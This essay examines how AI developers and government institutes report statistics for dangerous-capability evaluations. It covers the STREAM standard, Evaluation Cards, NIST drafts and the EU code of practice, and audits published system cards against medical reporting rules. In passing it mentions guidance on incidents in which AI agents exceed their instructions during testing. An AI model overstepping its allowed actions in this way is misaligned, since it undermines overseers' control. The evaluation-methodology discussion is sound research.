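*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish about a model's chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving further details. The standard is voluntary and covers benchmarks rather than uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber evaluations.

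Three of the criteria bear on evaluations with few targets:

- The report must give "the number of unique questions or other items" in the test. If the evaluator used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the original length and how the evaluator chose the items.
- It must include "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty", such as a confidence interval or standard error. Full credit also requires the number of runs.
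- It must give results under "major, safety-relevant variations" in the test, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that the evaluator didn't try any.

Under the first criterion, a reader of the eight-target example would at least learn that there were only eight targets. But STREAM leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator and has no criterion on dependence between trials. A report of "8 flaws, 25 runs each, 30% (95% CI 24% to 36%)" would therefore probably earn full marks for both sample size and uncertainty, even though that interval is far too narrow for a claim about flaws in general.

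The standard's own sample text has the same gap. It reports an invented score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten complete runs of a test. Another sample text gives the same score a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 points in the printed interval. The interval therefore seems to describe variation between runs on the same questions. If the test had 48 questions, like one described elsewhere in the standard, an interval for performance on questions of that kind in general could be as wide as 33% to 62%.

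Under STREAM, a report on an agentic evaluation, in which a model carries out a long task with tools, should give "the number of subtasks (or another clear indicator of task size)". A report could meet this criterion by stating that AISI's corporate network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, even though the evaluation has only one target.

The criterion on variations comes closest to requiring an influence check. Anthropic's Firefox run that excluded the two dominant flaws would satisfy it, but so would a run with different tools. An evaluator can therefore meet the criterion without checking whether one or two targets produced most of the successes.

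### Evaluation Cards and the international network

Developers have rarely adopted reporting forms that they must fill in by hand, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that collects published results automatically and flags missing information. They describe it as "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", so it doesn't require developers to report the number of targets or anything else.

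The software has processed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the outside parties had supplied 16.6% of them. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, and the score is low partly because the cards require so much documentation.

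An Evaluation Card organizes scores into five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a metric. The smallest group of questions with its own level is a "split", such as algebra within a mathematics test. A single target has no level, although one of the databases behind the cards can store results for individual questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators in July 2026. The document advises them to choose numbers of test items and trials that balance statistical power against cost, and notes that more varied items reduce the risk that a shared quirk affects the results. But it excludes the interpretation of results, agentic evaluations and uplift studies, so it hardly covers the evaluations that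 most often have few targets.

### What US agencies have published

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft on automated benchmarks called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying any claims based on the results. The comment period ended in March, but the international network was still citing the draft in July. NIST has also published statistical models that separate performance on a fixed test from performance on similar questions, but as research rather than a reporting rule.

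The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing hacking capabilities in August but didn't disclose the document or its metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The Information reported that the government was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework calls for reporting the number of targets.

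Other US guidance from the following months deals with different problems. In August, NIST (2026) introduced a draft of TEVV-Athlon, an adaptable framework for assessing an AI system's real-world effects. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing.

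The most relevant guidance may be NIST's draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, which opened for comment on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for advanced AI.) Comments close on 22 February 2027, so the final version could still require researchers to state whether they counted people, teams or tasks.

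### Is any of this binding?

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using protocols that reflect the state of the art. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

NAAIMES notes that the code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is correct for the test itself, and external validity if it also holds in real-world conditions. Arguably, "30%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 36%" lacks external validity if the evaluator presents it as a finding about software flaws in general. But the three terms alone don't require an evaluator to give the number of targets, name the unit of analysis or check for influence.

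The code also calls for companies to send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can expose a scoring error, but five trials out of 200 are too few to show that two targets produced most of the successes. The public may see only a summary of the company's report.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks. It doesn't specify what statistics a summary must contain.

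### What medical and animal researchers must report

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, as a model for STREAM. Since 2004 CONSORT has had an extension for cluster randomized trials, which assign a treatment to whole groups, such as medical practices. Under the 2012 version, researchers should report the number of clusters in each treatment group and in each analysis, how they allowed for clustering, and the intraclass correlation they found for each main outcome.

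ARRIVE 2.0, the 2020 guidelines for animal research, first requires authors to state the experimental unit, such as a single animal, a litter or a cage. They must then give the number of units in each group and, separately, the total number of animals. An author who measured 300 neurons in six mice could therefore report a sample size of 300 only by claiming that the neurons were the experimental units.

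| Item | STREAM | CONSORT extension | ARRIVE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of test items | Number of clusters | Number of experimental units |
| Unit of analysis | Not required | Number of clusters in each analysis | Experimental unit |
| Dependence | Not required | Intraclass correlation and method of analysis | Covered only by naming the unit |
| Influence of single units | Not required | Not required | Not required |

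All three leave out an influence check, perhaps because a typical medical trial has more clusters than a cyber evaluation has elaborate targets. Both older guidelines require authors to report which units they excluded, so readers can at least see whether they dropped an inconvenient one.

### Did the older rules change practice?

Noah Ivers and colleagues examined 300 cluster trials published between 2000 and 2008 to see whether the CONSORT extension had made a difference. Reporting improved significantly on five of 14 items, including the number of clusters. The trials' methods, such as allowing for clustering, did not improve significantly. Because this was a comparison over time, other changes in medical research may explain some of the improvement.

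Better evidence on the original ARRIVE guidelines comes from a randomized trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* that Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues published in 2019. The journal requested a completed ARRIVE checklist for about half of 1,689 manuscripts. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Of the 38 items, only reporting of how researchers housed and cared for the animals improved, from 52% to 74%.

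The *Nature* journals had more success with a mandatory checklist introduced in 2013. The NPQIP Collaborative Group checked whether papers on animal experiments covered randomization, blinding, exclusions and sample size. None of the *Nature* papers covered all four before the change, and about 16% did afterwards. The rate for similar papers from other publishers hardly changed.

This suggests that publishing requirements does little on its own to change practice. AI developers also publish their own reports, so no journal editor can send one back for omitting the number of targets. But that number takes only a few words to state, and the number of clusters was among the items that medical trials did start to report more often.

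### An audit of published evaluations

The table compares what several published evaluations disclose. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind examples are older than the others. They come from system cards that OpenAI published in early 2025 and Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, so they show how the companies presented their statistics then, not what their current models can do.

| Evaluation | Trials | Targets | Uncertainty, and unit resampled | Results per target | Influence check |
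|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview on Firefox, April 2026 | 250 | 50 crash categories in one engine | Count of successes | No, but the card mentions the two main flaws | Yes, a new run without the two flaws |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 on Firefox, September 2026 | 250 | 50 crash categories in one engine | Count of successes | No | No |
| UK AISI, Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 10 | 1 network | Range from worst run to best | Yes | Impossible with one target |
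| UK AISI and US CAISI, Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, 2026 | 10 | 1 network | Count of successes | Yes | Impossible with one target |
| UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, December 2026 | 12 | 1 network | Count of successes | Yes | Impossible with one target |
| OpenAI, capability tests, early 2025 | Several per problem | Varies by test | 95% interval, resampling attempts | For some tests | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 on hacking challenges, 2025 | 5 to 30 per challenge | Three sets of challenges | Number of challenges solved | No | No |

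The government institutes' results are the easiest to interpret because each success rate is for one named network. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on one network, so a reader can calculate an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 45% for its success rate on that network. The institutes have so few networks that they could hardly report the results any other way.

OpenAI's cards were the clearest about what their intervals covered. The company explained that it resampled a model's attempts and treated the problems as fixed, and warned that this could understate uncertainty when there were few problems. In the eight-target example, this method gives the standard error of 1.6 points, which applies only to those eight flaws.

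Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and allowed more attempts on complex challenges than on simple ones. A model that succeeds in 4% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in five attempts, but a 71% chance in 30. The number of challenges solved therefore depends partly on how many attempts the model made at each one.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 labels the intervals for some of its biology tests "bootstrap 95% CI", which doesn't specify what was resampled. In the eight-target example, resampling whole targets gives an interval almost nine times as wide as resampling trials within each target, and the label fits both. Readers would know which one Anthropic calculated if the label were "bootstrap over questions" or "bootstrap over answers to the same questions". For its index of AI capabilities, Anthropic did explain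 that it recalculated the result with random selections of benchmarks.

Anthropic's April run without the two flaws is the only influence check in the table, and also the most informative result in the audit.

### Is AI research in general any better?

AI research papers often don't report uncertainty at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks for AI agents that report scores without formal confidence intervals, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair. It notes that such tests are expensive because each task can involve many steps and paid access to models.

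Some researchers state what their intervals cover. *FlyAOC* tests how well agents collect published facts about fruit-fly genes. Facts about the same gene are related, so *FlyAOC* computes its intervals by resampling whole genes. It warns that these intervals don't show how much the scores would vary if the agents repeated the work.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, has only 15 cases. It computes intervals by resampling whole cases and includes a simulation of how well this works with so few. In the simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. Cluster-robust t intervals did better, at 93% to 95%. The paper also reports these t intervals, such as 30% to 64% for a rate of 47%.

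All of this fits in one paragraph, so a developer could report the same information for each evaluation in a system card without making the card much longer.

### Could results for each target help attackers?

Results for each target can reveal which attacks work. If a developer reported that its model always succeeds against a particular unpatched flaw, attackers would know which flaw to try first. A breakdown of a biology test could show which steps towards a weapon the model helps with most. Detailed reports can also leak test items, which may then end up in later models' training data. The international network advises evaluators to reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private.

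But a developer can publish a success count for each target without describing the targets. The eight-target example identifies its flaws only by number, and readers can still see that targets 1 and 2 account for 49 of the 60 successes. They can't judge whether those two flaws resemble ones that are common in real software.

An outside body can judge details that a developer withholds from readers. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors, so it has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR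 will publish the results of its risk assessments.

In the eight-target example, an outside evaluator could confirm that leaving out any one target never lowers the success rate below 20%, and that leaving out two can lower it to 7%. Neither statement would help an attacker. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but that is better than having no influence check. In cyber evaluations, the developer can often publish more once the software's owner has fixed the flaws, as Mozilla did in Firefox 148 for those used in Anthropic's test.

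### Is there time before a release?

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that teams often evaluate models under intense time pressure because companies release them on tight commercial schedules. Every extra reporting requirement could take hours away from testing, and people make mistakes when they rush.

This justifies using few targets, since no developer can build a network like Zero Energy in the last week before a release, but it doesn't justify failing to report how few there were. An evaluator already needs the success count for each target to calculate the 30% properly, so publishing a table of those counts takes almost no extra work. Recalculating the rate leaving out one target at a time takes a computer a fraction of a second. *FlyAOC* likewise calculated its intervals from saved results, without new runs.

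Rerunning the whole test without certain targets takes time and money, but a developer can release the model first and publish that result later, unless the release decision depends on it. STREAM also asks developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which would show readers how rushed the analysis was.

### Do intervals distract from larger doubts?

Many people who work on evaluations worry more about whether a test measures the right thing than about its confidence interval. Batalis argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments and that readers should interpret them as carefully as any other experiment. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to testing whether models behave harmfully, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A test with thousands of biology questions could have a very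 narrow interval and still provide little evidence about whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

A printed interval can also leave out sources of doubt, though readers may assume it covers them all. For example, the exact interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy didn't account for the internal access that AISI had accidentally given the model in every run.

This is a serious objection to printing an interval without explanation. But omitting the interval doesn't make the test more valid, and it hides even the uncertainty that the evaluator can calculate. False precision usually comes from choosing the wrong unit of analysis, and an interval as wide as 7% to 70% doesn't suggest precision. The evaluator can also state what the interval leaves out. *DMAIC-Bench*, for example, explains that its intervals cover variation between its cases, "not across a population of vendors".

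The objection holds when the targets don't represent any definable population, but even then STREAM's uncertainty criterion gives evaluators a reason to report an overall interval. A report that lists five targets with no intervals could score lower than one that pools all their trials and gives a narrow, misleading interval. An evaluator can instead give an exact interval for each target, which should satisfy the criterion without implying anything about other targets.
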